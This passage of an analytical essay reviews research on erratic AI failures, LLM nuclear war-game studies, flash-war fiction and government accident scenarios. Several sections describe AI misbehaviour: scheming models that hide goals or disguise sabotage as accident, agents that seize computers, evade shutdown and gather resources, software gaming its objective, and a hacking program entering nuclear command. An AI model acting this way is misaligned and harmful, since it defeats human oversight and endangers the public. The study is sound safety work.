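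RobertM objects that the small models missed the bottom because they could not follow the path, not because they were aiming at something else. He argues that their bias was a lack of skill, so its decline is almost no evidence about whether a powerful AI would have the wrong goals. David Johnston, who defended the paper in the comments, thought the experiment provided some evidence that models learn the right target first, but left open how strong that evidence was.

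In a last experiment, Hägele and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini answer every GPQA question 320 times and averaged its answers in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size while bias stayed the same. With a bias² of 1 and a variance of 9, for example, averaging nine answers would cut incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. An AI that acts in the world can seldom average this way, because it cannot undo an action and try again.

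### Why errors might scatter

Hägele and colleagues did not investigate the cause of the incoherence, but they offer two arguments for expecting it. The first is mathematical. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each word or action leads to the next according to some rule, and only a tiny fraction of all possible dynamical systems steadily pursue one fixed objective. RobertM responded with a reply written by Claude Opus 4.5, which pointed out that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare. Developers train language models at great expense to be good at pursuing goals, rather than picking systems at random.

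The other argument, that small deviations add up over a long task unless something corrects them, has support from elsewhere. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that in 11 families of leading models, agents (AI models that carry out tasks by using software tools) drifted gradually away from the sequence of steps that usually succeeds, and that a single early mistake was not usually the cause. The study also found that a model goes wrong in much the same way each time on tasks it always fails, while its path varies most on tasks it sometimes fails.

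### Measurements on newer models

These experiments used models that were current in summer 2025, and models from late 2026 are far more capable. Newer studies measure consistency in several other ways, so the results are hard to compare.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted each task five times. They scored its consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the fraction of attempts that succeeded. The score is 1 for a model that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Four successes out of five give only 0.36. Consistency remained low in every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem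 in more ways and so vary more in which one they try.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) gave seven newer models 100 difficult programming tasks, again with five attempts at each and with partial credit for incomplete work. The spread in the table is the average standard deviation of a model's scores on the same task.

| Model | Average score (%) | Tasks fully solved at least once | Tasks fully solved all five times | Spread (points) | Median steps |
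|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | 47 | 9 | 13.6 | 160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 36 | 15 | 7.3 | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | 25 | 1 | 16.9 | 127 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 | 9 | 1 | 11.0 | 166 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5 | 5 | 0 | 10.9 | 137 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5 | 9 | 0 | 13.0 | 160 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 | 4 | 0 | 10.1 | 73 |

The models were still inconsistent. Claude Fable 5.1 fully solved 25 tasks at least once but only one of them every time. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result for a model in Anthropic's Sonnet line, which passed 24 tasks at least once and only 12 on every run. However, models that took more steps were not always less consistent. GPT-6 Astra took the fewest steps and was the most consistent, as the hot mess theory would suggest, but Gemini 3.8 Flash took the most steps and was more consistent than Claude Fable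 5.1.

The table also allows a rough estimate of error incoherence. Scores run from 0 to 100, so the standard deviation on any one task cannot be much more than 50 points, which limits the variance behind the averages. Variance therefore makes up at most about two fifths of the squared error for Claude Opus 5.5, and about a quarter or less for each of the other models. Most of the lost marks were due to bias. This bias doesn't look like the pursuit of a wrong goal, because Vrdoljak and colleagues had selected the tasks for their difficulty and the models kept falling short in the same places.

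Inconsistency across repeated attempts at an identical task is only part of the problem, because real situations never recur exactly. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine leading models through three simulated dilemmas. In one, an AI that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but there are signs that waiting will let the spill spread. They wrote each dilemma in five different wordings with the same facts. At a given level of danger, the wording alone made a difference of up to 99 percentage points in how often a model acted. This resembles the scenario in which a chemical plant runs well for months until, one night, the AI in charge opens the wrong valve. However, the dilemmas were deliberately balanced so finely that a slight change could alter a model's decision, and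 most decisions in a plant are not like that.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that the most capable models behave very consistently across 16 prompts that ask for different judgements and decisions about the same cases. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) concludes from a range of studies that coherence improves with scale and that developers increasingly train for it directly. In *Incoherent Values?*, however, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found no such improvement with scale. They checked whether models that chose one outcome over another would choose a better version of the first outcome at least as often. Among three sizes of GPT-5.4, the middle one did best, passing 54% of these checks without reasoning and 74% with it. The largest passed 41% and 59%. All three did much better when they could reason first.

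These studies use "coherence" to mean different things. A model may have consistent preferences and still fail at one long task in five. The newer results broadly support Hägele and colleagues on whether models behave the same way when a task is repeated, which matters most for erratic failure. Findings still conflict on whether increasing model size makes the problem better or worse.

### What the measure leaves out

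Part of the dispute over the paper was about its terminology. One of its authors replied to RobertM that "coherence" had caused confusion, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence" instead.

A new name does not address RobertM's main example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so its incoherence is almost 1, even though it is hardly ever wrong. By the same measure, a rock is perfectly coherent because it does the same thing every time. Johnston replied that the paper is about highly capable systems, so rocks are beside the point. That seems to answer the rock example, but not the nearly perfect model. How much damage an AI does depends on the size and consequences of its errors, which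 can't be determined from the share of error due to variance.

The measure is also a poor detector of hidden goals. A scheming AI would presumably answer science questions correctly, so its secret goal would add nothing to its error, and its remaining mistakes could be as scattered as any other AI's. RobertM makes this point, describing schemers that look incoherent but friendly during the measurement. The measure might not even distinguish sabotage from accident. An AI that deliberately failed the same test in one run out of twenty would get an incoherence of 0.95, the same as one that failed it that often by accident. Another reader noted that good players of many games randomise on purpose, which the formula would also count as incoherence. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known right answer and that hidden goals remain a separate problem.

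Johnston offers the best argument for a link between the two. People who fear a takeover often believe that an AI's skills will carry over to new situations better than its good intentions will. Such an AI would be competent at the wrong thing, so it should fail in the same way repeatedly. For example, a game-playing program whose makers wanted it to collect a coin learned to run to the right instead, and did so consistently. If advanced models fail inconsistently, that counts somewhat against the fear. The argument is somewhat persuasive for an AI that pursues a wrong goal openly, but much less so for one that waits to act on it. Johnston sums up the paper as "extremely weak evidence" that far more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

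An incoherent AI can still be powerful. Sohl-Dickstein suggested in his essay that an entity's effective power is roughly its raw capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% of it coherently would have an effective power of 30, compared with 9 for an agent with a capability of 10 that applies 90%. A commenter on RobertM's post similarly argued that a young civilisation of orcas would be much safer living beside nematode worms than beside humans, even if the worms were more coherent. So a takeover could still happen even if the hot mess theory is entirely correct.

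Predicting accidents from the measure is also difficult because incoherence may be several faults with different causes. Another LessWrong reader proposed three. A warning that an agent read early on may stop influencing it after thousands of words of other work. The agent may fail to check for a danger that one question or one look at a file would have revealed. Or it may have a gap in its values, so that it understands the situation and does the harmful thing anyway. One could tell these apart by repeating the warning just before the decision, and then by giving the agent an easy way to ask for more information. Failures that continued after both changes would suggest a gap in its values.

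The same reader expects the first fault to explain most of the incoherence in long tasks, which is plausible but untested. The last fault fits the label less well, because a real gap in an AI's values would often produce the same harmful act every time, and would then count as bias.

### From wrong answers to a meltdown

The distracted reactor operator is an AI that loses track of its task. For a meltdown to follow, the AI has to abandon its work until the plant is in danger, and the alarms, automatic shutdowns and human colleagues must all fail to prevent it. The measurements bear only on the AI's lapse. They make it plausible that an AI that usually runs a plant well would sometimes go wrong on a long, complicated job, in a way its operators had not seen before.

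The outcome also depends on the plant. At Three Mile Island the automatic shutdown worked, and the core melted only after further faults and mistakes. An AI that merely stopped paying attention would leave most such protections in place. One that kept acting on a mistaken idea of the plant's condition, as the human crew did, would be more dangerous. An AI distracted by French poetry is therefore probably not the best example of the risk.

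The experiments also provide little evidence about how bad an erratic failure would be, since a wrong answer to a science question harms nobody. Rabanser and colleagues examined severity in a simulated customer-service job where agents could change bookings and issue refunds. The newest models broke the rules less often than older ones, most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds. That is mildly reassuring, but the basic test consisted of only 26 tasks with five runs of each. If a model did something disastrous once in 10,000 runs, 130 runs would have about a 1.3% chance of catching it, but a model handling a million jobs a day would do it about 100 times daily.

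## Accidental war at machine speed

A failure that happens once in 10,000 runs matters most where one failure can kill millions, and the most detailed stories about unreliable machines are about nuclear war. A flash war is a military escalation in which automated systems react to one another faster than people can understand what is happening, as trading programs did in the 2010 flash crash. James Johnson, a specialist in nuclear strategy at the University of Aberdeen, has published several flash war scenarios. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, made a short film of another. In most of these stories, people stay formally in charge, and the disaster comes largely from actions they approve.

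### Johnson's flash wars

Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* (2023) opens with a fictional war between China and the United States in June 2025. The war kills millions of people in less than two hours, and afterwards nobody on either side can explain exactly what happened. *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review in Arms Control Today, concludes from this scenario that AI systems with no control over nuclear weapons could still combine with other systems to produce an escalation that their supervisors cannot follow.

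*Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) sets the war in 2030 and gives a timeline for it. Each government has put an AI adviser into service before finishing the tests. The United States has SPRS, which was designed for non-lethal work such as logistics and cyber operations, and China has SIAS. Neither system can launch a nuclear weapon by itself.

At 6:30 one morning, a Taiwanese coast guard boat collides with and sinks an unmanned Chinese vessel that is spying in Taiwanese waters. Deepfakes and automated social media accounts inflame the incident, and within 20 minutes it passes the threshold Beijing had set in advance for taking action. By 7:15 hackers are attacking American and Taiwanese military networks, China's automated logistics systems have started up, and mobile launchers for Chinese nuclear missiles seem to be moving. SPRS classifies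 all this as a serious threat and recommends a show of force. Five minutes later, at 7:25, the White House sends an autonomous bomber over the strait. Johnson leaves open why the launchers were moving. If the logistics software moved them, SPRS wrongly treated an automatic routine as a decision by the Chinese government.

SIAS makes the next mistake. At 7:35 it reports more communication between the US Pacific command and the Pentagon, as would be expected while the Americans are organising a bomber flight. It soon treats this as a sign of a surprise attack, and at 7:45 it advises China to strike first, with conventional weapons, at targets such as the American base on Guam. Chinese commanders have come to rely on SIAS and approve the strike in five minutes.

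After that approval, war can no longer be avoided, and the SPRS warning at 7:55 of an imminent attack is correct. The system recommends a limited nuclear strike to make China stop, and Washington launches one. Millions of people die before the two governments agree to a ceasefire. The designers cannot explain why their systems gave the advice they did, partly because encryption and privacy rules had kept anyone from storing usable records. Investigators find it reassuring that neither side used fully autonomous weapons.

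A shorter account by Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, starts with the same collision but changes most of what follows. China's command system classifies the collision as a deliberate provocation and recommends surveillance drones and missile defences. Taiwan's system classifies these as aggression and deploys coastal missile batteries without a human decision. Both systems then misclassify routine manoeuvres as preparations to attack. Operators cannot keep up with the stream of recommendations, diplomats are left out, and within 48 hours there is a limited nuclear exchange.

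This version is less convincing. It has no identifiable point of no return and goes from missile batteries to nuclear weapons without describing the decision in between. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so another country, presumably the United States, must have joined the war.

In a companion scenario, Operation Island Freedom, machines do more on their own. In the 2024 version, Chinese drones too far away to contact their controllers attack an American aircraft carrier. An American bomber then strikes the naval base that houses China's nuclear-armed submarines, and China responds by setting off a nuclear device high above the sea near Hawaii. Each government intends its move as a limited signal but cannot interpret the other's.

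### *Artificial Escalation*

The published backstory to *Artificial Escalation*, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 short film, shows the chain of causes more clearly. The United States buys an AI adviser called TLDR, trained until its advice closely matches that of human experts. China builds a similar one. On 26 October 2032, at about 2:18 a.m. Colorado time, a malfunctioning Chinese drone strays into Taiwanese airspace. TLDR correctly identifies the drone and offers Taiwan's commanders a choice of responses, and they choose to shoot it down.

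China's commanders consider this an overreaction. They have been looking for an excuse to test an AI hacking program, and they release it into Taiwan's network. Its makers had discouraged it from entering nuclear command systems but had not made that impossible. The program finds a link to the American military network and gets into the nuclear command system through a fax machine in Nebraska. TLDR requests a higher alert level, and an operator agrees.

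The machines take the next few steps in 24 seconds, without human involvement. A Chinese monitoring system detects the American alert and raises its own. TLDR responds by readying American anti-missile defences, which it is authorised to do without permission. Experts had taught the Chinese system that an American nuclear attack would begin this way, although the Americans actually planned to ready the defences late to avoid causing alarm. The Chinese system orders China's mobile missiles to new positions and floods American networks with false data.

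These data are unlike any TLDR has processed before, and its designers set it to overreact because they assumed a person could always overrule it. When it recommends DEFCON 2, the second-highest level of military readiness, its operator passes the recommendation on and the officers treat it almost as an order.

Both sides can still back down at this point, but the Chinese adviser suggests moving small unmanned submarines closer to the American missile submarines they are following, and its operators agree. One of these drones comes too near the USS *Nebraska*, whose crew launch a decoy torpedo. The drone is programmed not to attack without a coded order, but also to destroy itself to avoid capture. It blows itself up beside the hull, sinking the *Nebraska* with everyone aboard, and the Chinese command does not know this has happened.

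The US President approves a cyberattack that disables 176 Chinese warheads. Taiwan, already exchanging fire with Chinese aircraft, launches 34 cruise missiles at the mainland. The missiles carry conventional warheads but could have carried nuclear ones, and no one has a trusted line to Beijing to say which. China, which recently adopted a policy of launching its missiles on warning of an attack, launches them at 3:51 a.m., about an hour and a half after the drone went astray. Several hundred million people die in the first week, and nearly eight billion are left to starve as soot from the fires blocks the sun.

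The loss of the *Nebraska* is the best example of an erratic failure in these stories. Both of the drone's rules were sensible, but its owners did not foresee how the rules would combine in a situation nobody had trained it for. The failure was so deadly because governments had already put missiles of ambiguous type on Taiwan without allowing inspections, adopted launch on warning, and never set up a reliable hotline. Perrow would call such a system tightly coupled.

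### Fiction as a research method

Johnson defends these stories as research. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no two nuclear powers have fought each other with AI, so there are no cases to study. Statistical models of conflict mostly forecast civil wars, and they depend on past records. Work on deterrence relies heavily on the rivalries between the United States and the Soviet Union and between India and Pakistan. A scenario can include technology missing from the historical record, provided it already exists or somebody is developing it.

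*Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age*, an earlier paper by Johnson (2022), gives a psychological reason. People tend to see the future as open and the past as inevitable. Someone asked in 1913 about the chances of avoiding a world war would have answered very differently from someone asked in 2022. Planners also settle on an "official future", a set of shared assumptions that few question. Johnson thinks this is partly why so many experts failed to foresee the collapse of the Soviet Union. He hopes a detailed story of a different future will shake planners' confidence that they could control a nuclear crisis.

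Johnson's 2024 article uses its scenarios to examine the stability–instability paradox, the idea that nuclear-armed rivals feel freer to start small fights because neither dares to start a nuclear war. Most scholars who accept it assume that the fear of nuclear war will also keep the small fights small. Johnson argues that they can get out of control, and concludes that his scenarios support this. That seems too strong, since he wrote both the collision and its outcome, which is a war of 85 minutes in one version and 48 hours in another. He concedes that nobody can prove such a scenario false, that many are contrived, and that stories about war with China often repeat what American security officials already believe. The scenarios are more useful for finding weak points, such as a strike that commanders approve in five minutes, than for judging how likely a war is.

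### What language models do in war games

Researchers can test part of this scenario by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries or asking them for advice in a crisis. Erratic escalation matters most for an accidental war because a test could miss it. A model that recommended a nuclear strike every time would also be dangerous, but the first test would reveal it.

The early results looked erratic. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model run eight countries for 14 simulated days. They tested five models in three situations, with ten runs of each. All five escalated, even when the game began peacefully. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a score for how severe the countries' actions were rose by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no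 reliable pattern. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose one. But a version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7% of the time, once explaining, "We have it! Let's use it."

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested five models that answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Each model advised an American president on a simulated crisis over Taiwan, and the researchers collected 20 answers at a time. The answers differed in substance as well as in wording. For most of the models, rephrasing the question without changing its meaning could cause more variation than the random sampling that normally makes a model's answers differ.

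A setting called temperature controls that randomness. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral 7B, and ten runs per setting. Turning the temperature down almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48% and narrowed its range from about 1–12 to about 1–5. Telling the model to think about de-escalation cut the average by 57%. The most peaceful actions score −2 and a nuclear strike scores 60, so an occasional wild choice raises the average far more often than it lowers it. This is probably why lower randomness reduced the average as well as the range.

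Newer models have behaved more consistently. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. GPT-5.2 used them in only 17% of games with no fixed end, but in every game with a deadline. No model ever made a concession, even when losing badly. Only Gemini seemed erratic. Its actions matched its announced intentions half the time, compared with nearly three quarters for the other two, though it described its unpredictability as a deliberate tactic.

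Deadlines had a similar effect in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), a study of 320 games in which each of four models was tested 20 times under each set of rules. War broke out in 65% of the basic games and in 81% of those with more players. When the models could talk to each other, the figure fell to 42.5%. When they knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, war broke out in every game.

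Payne's games also included accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one and only that player knew it was a mistake. Two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear wars began when an accident escalated a move by GPT-5.2. These were the closest the experiments came to an accidental war, but the fault came from the rules of the game. GPT-5.2 had also already chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a large nuclear campaign in the other, so the accidents had little room to make things worse.

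Other tests show both habits. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that was already winning and whose enemy could not retaliate. In English, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 each recommended a nuclear strike in all 30 runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended one in 12 of 30 runs. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised its rate from 40% to 93%, and when the whole prompt was in Japanese, without that instruction, the rate was zero. The high rates are weak evidence of how the models would act in a real crisis, because the prompt presented the problem as a game, told the models that their leaders expected to win, and never mentioned civilians. The swings in Sonnet's rate are more worrying, because a staff officer might easily add such an instruction without expecting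 it to matter.

The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. Two specialists in international relations wrote the scenarios, 76 of which concerned a nuclear-armed state in a crisis. The models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. They answered each prompt five times, with the options in a different order each time. In these crises, the models chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of those answers were threats.

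| Model | Prompts with the same answer all five times (%) | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 | 13 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47 | 21 |
| Qwen3 | 37 | 27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36 | 20 |
| GLM-4.7 | 31 | 34 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25 | 42 |

Across all the models, the five answers to a crisis prompt agreed only 43% of the time. On 11% of the prompts, a model recommended doing nothing in one run and a nuclear option in another. GLM and DeepSeek chose nuclear options most often and were also the least consistent. For about 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers, it gave a non-nuclear answer to the same prompt in another run. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose to actually use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

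The models are fairly consistent on average but often erratic from one run to the next. Deadlines reliably make them more aggressive, yet the same briefing can produce a conventional threat on one attempt and a nuclear threat on another. A real crisis happens only once, and a few test runs may not show how a model will respond to it.

The evidence therefore partly fits the flash war scenario. Johnson's plot would also work with two perfectly consistent advisers if nobody had tested them against each other, as happened with consistent trading programs in the flash crash. The experiments used simplified questions, and none tested the leading models of late 2026. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, so the models may be no less consistent than a group of generals.

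### Who would give the order

The best objection to the flash war comes from P. W. Singer, a writer on military technology who likes this kind of fiction. He and August Cole coined the term "fictional intelligence" for stories that help officials plan, and Johnson cites them both. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) argues that using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision, and that no leader would hand it to a machine or follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. Elected leaders would face a public outcry if they did, and most are confident in themselves. Autocrats are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch.

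Law and military practice also make AI control of nuclear launches less likely. A US defence act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. Armed forces want AI to find and strike moving targets, whereas nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. Singer mentions a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

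He is also impatient with the war games, though he misreports one when he writes that the models in Payne's study reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time. That figure is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats. All-out nuclear war happened in only three of the 21 games.

Singer's objection works well against stories in which a computer launches the missiles, but less well against the 2030 war and *Artificial Escalation*, where people approve the decisive attacks. Singer thinks AI is making nuclear war more likely by feeding an arms race and by changing what leaders see and how long they have to think. Fake images have already misled the leaders of nuclear powers, he writes, and military AI will make mistakes because no two wars are alike. He also expects opposing military AIs to interact for the first time in a real crisis, since no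 country will reveal its systems beforehand.

Time may be the bigger problem. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning of a nuclear attack and decide how to respond. Singer estimates that hypersonic glide weapons, which steer around radar and defences with the help of AI, cut this to less than ten minutes. People under such pressure tend to settle on the first idea they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, many of the most dangerous proposals came in the first days, and the Americans had time to drop them.

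A reader replied to Singer that a leader with a brilliant adviser always at hand would surely consult it, if only as one voice among many. The reader also doubted that humans would keep control of retaliation, because the Soviet Union had built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to automate it. Singer's confidence that leaders will not follow a machine against their own judgement also depends on their having had time to form one. The Chinese commanders in Johnson's story have five minutes, and most of what they know about the crisis comes from SIAS.

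The 2030 war is probably least believable at its end, when Washington answers a conventional attack with nuclear weapons because SPRS recommends it. The earlier decisions, to fly a bomber or raise an alert, are much more ordinary, and officers might well take a machine's advice on them. These experiments cannot show whether officers would take bad advice, because none of them put a person between the model and the decision. Jensen and colleagues list that as a subject for future research.

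## Peacetime accident scenarios written for governments and the public

The flash war stories depend on two rival governments already close to fighting. Peacetime accident scenarios start from more ordinary events, such as a software update or a misleading headline. In 2023, ahead of an international summit on AI safety, the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) consulted more than 70 experts and wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030 to help officials test their policies. One of the five is titled "Unpredictable Advanced AI".

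### Unpredictable Advanced AI

The story in GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) begins in 2025, when a conflict disrupts the supply of advanced computer chips and only the big AI companies can afford what is left. Open source developers, who publish their work for anyone to use and change, turn to methods that need less computing power. Several well-known researchers leave the big companies to join them because they worry that a few firms hold too much power. In the late 2020s these developers combine several narrow AI systems into agents that can independently plan and carry out long, complicated tasks. The big companies catch up within weeks, but by then the agents are available to anyone, and they have few built-in safeguards. GO-Science scores this future 5 out of 5 for capability and for access, and 1 for safety.

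GO-Science describes harm from both accidents and misuse, but its examples of misuse are much more serious. The accidents happen because agents put their task ahead of any damage they cause, pirating software and taking over other people's data and computers to finish a job. Most users try to limit these side effects, but some fail. GO-Science says accidental harm becomes more frequent and severe, but gives no example worse than a hijacked computer. Misuse leads to cyberattacks on British infrastructure and public services. By 2030, terrorist groups are also using AI to develop biological weapons, and it seems only a matter of time before one of them succeeds.

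The title is therefore a little misleading. These agents are unpredictable in that their developers did not foresee what they would do, but an agent that seizes computers whenever it needs them is behaving quite consistently. Its behavior is an example of reckless task pursuit. The most dangerous people in the story also have clear goals. The public is divided over the agents because they also help scientists develop new vaccines and energy storage materials.

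GO-Science left any British government response out of the story so that departments could try out their own, but it lists implications for policy. Laws might have to cover anyone who adapts or uses an open model, since rules for large companies would miss most of the people involved. Officials would need ways to discourage misuse and to track, control or shut down a model after its release, especially during a large cyberattack. They would also have to weigh any restriction against the discoveries it might prevent, and work with other governments, because open models cross borders freely. Shutting down a released model is the hardest of these, as thousands of people may have copied it onto their own machines.

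### What replaced it in 2026

GO-Science published a new set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. A high security score in the table means that AI mostly does what its operators intend and that attackers do limited damage with it.

| Scenario | Capability (1–5) | Security (1–5) | Part played by AI that goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | Agents sometimes surprise their operators by deleting emails or documents |
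| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | Operators lose control of some systems, which cause service outages and evade shutdown |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | Dangerous incidents before 2030 lead to much better safety methods |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | Systems generally act as intended, and the main harm is unemployment |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | The leading system hides its goals and controls critical infrastructure |

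Unpredictability is no longer the main driver of any scenario. It matters most in Open Frontier, where operators occasionally lose control of their systems through misalignment, sabotage or "cascading multi-agent failures", in which one agent's failure spreads to others. Such a cascade could be a normal accident in Perrow's sense. But the escaped systems then pursue "unpredictable objectives" by running vast numbers of copies, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, so what may have begun as an accident quickly becomes a scenario about AI seeking power.

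According to an annex, Augmented Growth replaced Unpredictable Advanced AI, and GO-Science merged the older scenario with another from 2023, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", to create Take-Off because the two overlapped. GO-Science says that both older scenarios covered misaligned AI and that Take-Off defines that risk more clearly.

Most of the accidents disappeared in the merger, and errors are exceptionally rare in Take-Off. The danger comes from a system that picked up hidden goals during training, and its occasional incidents only look isolated. The main remnant of the earlier accident theme is a warning that conflicts could escalate because AI systems act in unintended ways or automated decisions lead to miscalculation.

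Across the 2026 set, AI becomes more reliable as it becomes more capable, until it starts to scheme. The agents that delete the wrong files appear in the futures where progress has slowed. None of the five stories is about a very capable AI that still fails erratically while millions of people rely on it, which is the future the hot mess theory predicts. The evidence on whether inconsistency shrinks as models improve is mixed, so the omission seems a real gap in a set meant to cover a wide range of futures.

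### CSET's accident stories of 2021

An older collection covers that ground better, though the AI in it is less capable. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) contains about a dozen short disaster stories written for American policymakers. Arnold and Toner worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The collection is now dated, since it came out more than a year before ChatGPT and its machines are mostly specialised systems that recognise images or run power stations. Arnold and Toner sorted the failures into three types, using a framework from researchers at the AI company DeepMind.

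In a failure of robustness, the system receives an unusual input and malfunctions. For example, a chemical company in Cleveland installs an AI that decides when the plant can safely open its exhaust vents. It works so well for months that the staff come to trust it. Then a windstorm disrupts several sensors, but the AI keeps reporting that all is safe, and the operators leave the vents open. Managers elsewhere in the plant have just started an unscheduled production run for an impatient customer, which produces a cloud of chlorine that drifts towards the city centre.

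A specification failure happens when designers' instructions leave out something the designers care about. In one scenario, a chipmaker tells its factory software to minimise unplanned stoppages on the packaging line. The software finds a sequence of commands that makes six lithography machines, each worth more than $100 million, overheat and melt. With no chips to pack, the packaging line never starts, so it never stops unexpectedly, and the company goes bankrupt.

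The remaining type, a failure of assurance, occurs when people cannot properly monitor or control a system. In the example scenario, New York hospitals use an AI to distribute emergency patients among them during a bad flu season. It works very well until midnight on New Year's Eve, when it starts sending ambulances from all over the city to a few hospitals in Queens, and patients die in the traffic outside. The dispatchers notice the odd pattern but do nothing, because the system's strange decisions have always turned out well. One of them later says that they "just figured the AI knew what it was doing".

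The chlorine leak and ambulance scenarios are close to erratic failure because in both, a trusted system suddenly goes wrong in a way its users could not have foreseen. The chip factory scenario is a case of specification gaming, and the software would presumably melt the machines again if somebody replaced them. Arnold and Toner based most of the stories on real incidents, which makes the individual faults believable. The harm usually depends on additional bad luck, such as the urgent order in Cleveland.

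Arnold and Toner also list conditions that make serious accidents more likely. These include complexity and speed, much as in Perrow's theory, along with competitive pressure and untrained or distracted users. Their last condition, which played little part at Three Mile Island, is that a single AI model may run in many places at once, so one flaw can cause damage in all of them.

### One update, many cars

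Correlated failure is the failure of many systems at once because they share a model, data, an update or a trigger. Arnold and Toner illustrate it with a scenario in which a company trains its driverless taxis to brake when they detect a human face close to the windscreen. Engineers test the feature by stepping in front of moving taxis, which stop in time. The company then sends the update to all its taxis. Buses in several cities carry advertisements for a Bruce Springsteen tour, and the taxis mistake the singer's printed face for a pedestrian's. They stop short whenever they come near one of these buses, which soon causes thousands of collisions.

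A hypothetical example shows why sharing software matters so much. Suppose a fleet has 100,000 cars, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of braking hard for no reason. If the cars fail independently, the fleet averages about ten false stops a day. Some days will bring five and others fifteen, but the chance of more than 30 on any given day is below one in ten million.

Now suppose that all the cars run the same software, and that each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that something sets off the same fault in every car. Each car is as reliable as before, and the long-run average is still ten false stops a day. But now all 100,000 cars brake on the same day, about once in 27 years, so the fleet would probably have a perfect record for its first five years. A regulator who looked only at the failure rate per car could not tell the two fleets apart, or might even prefer the second.

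Real faults usually fall between these extremes, because not every car encounters the trigger. The damage depends on how often the cars encounter it and how long the company takes to react. If the fleet passes 3,000 of the Springsteen buses an hour, half of the false stops cause a collision, and the company takes two hours to notice the problem and withdraw the update, there will be 3,000 collisions. A fleet ten times as large would have 30,000 in the same time.

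Any taxi with the update would brake for any of these buses every time, so no individual taxi in this story behaves erratically. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, the error is bias. It looks like a sudden breakdown only because the update and the advertisements arrived at about the same time. Erratic taxis would be safer in one respect, because their mistakes would be scattered over different days and streets.

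Thomas (2026) takes the same idea to a wider public in *Where will AI strike first?*, a Spectator article that considers what the AI equivalent of Chernobyl might be. In one candidate scenario, hundreds of identical cars misread the same common road situation in cities across a continent after an overnight update. Thomas considers this plausible but less likely than a market crash, and thinks the first real sign of trouble will be the collapse of the film and video-game industries.

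### Wooldridge's warning

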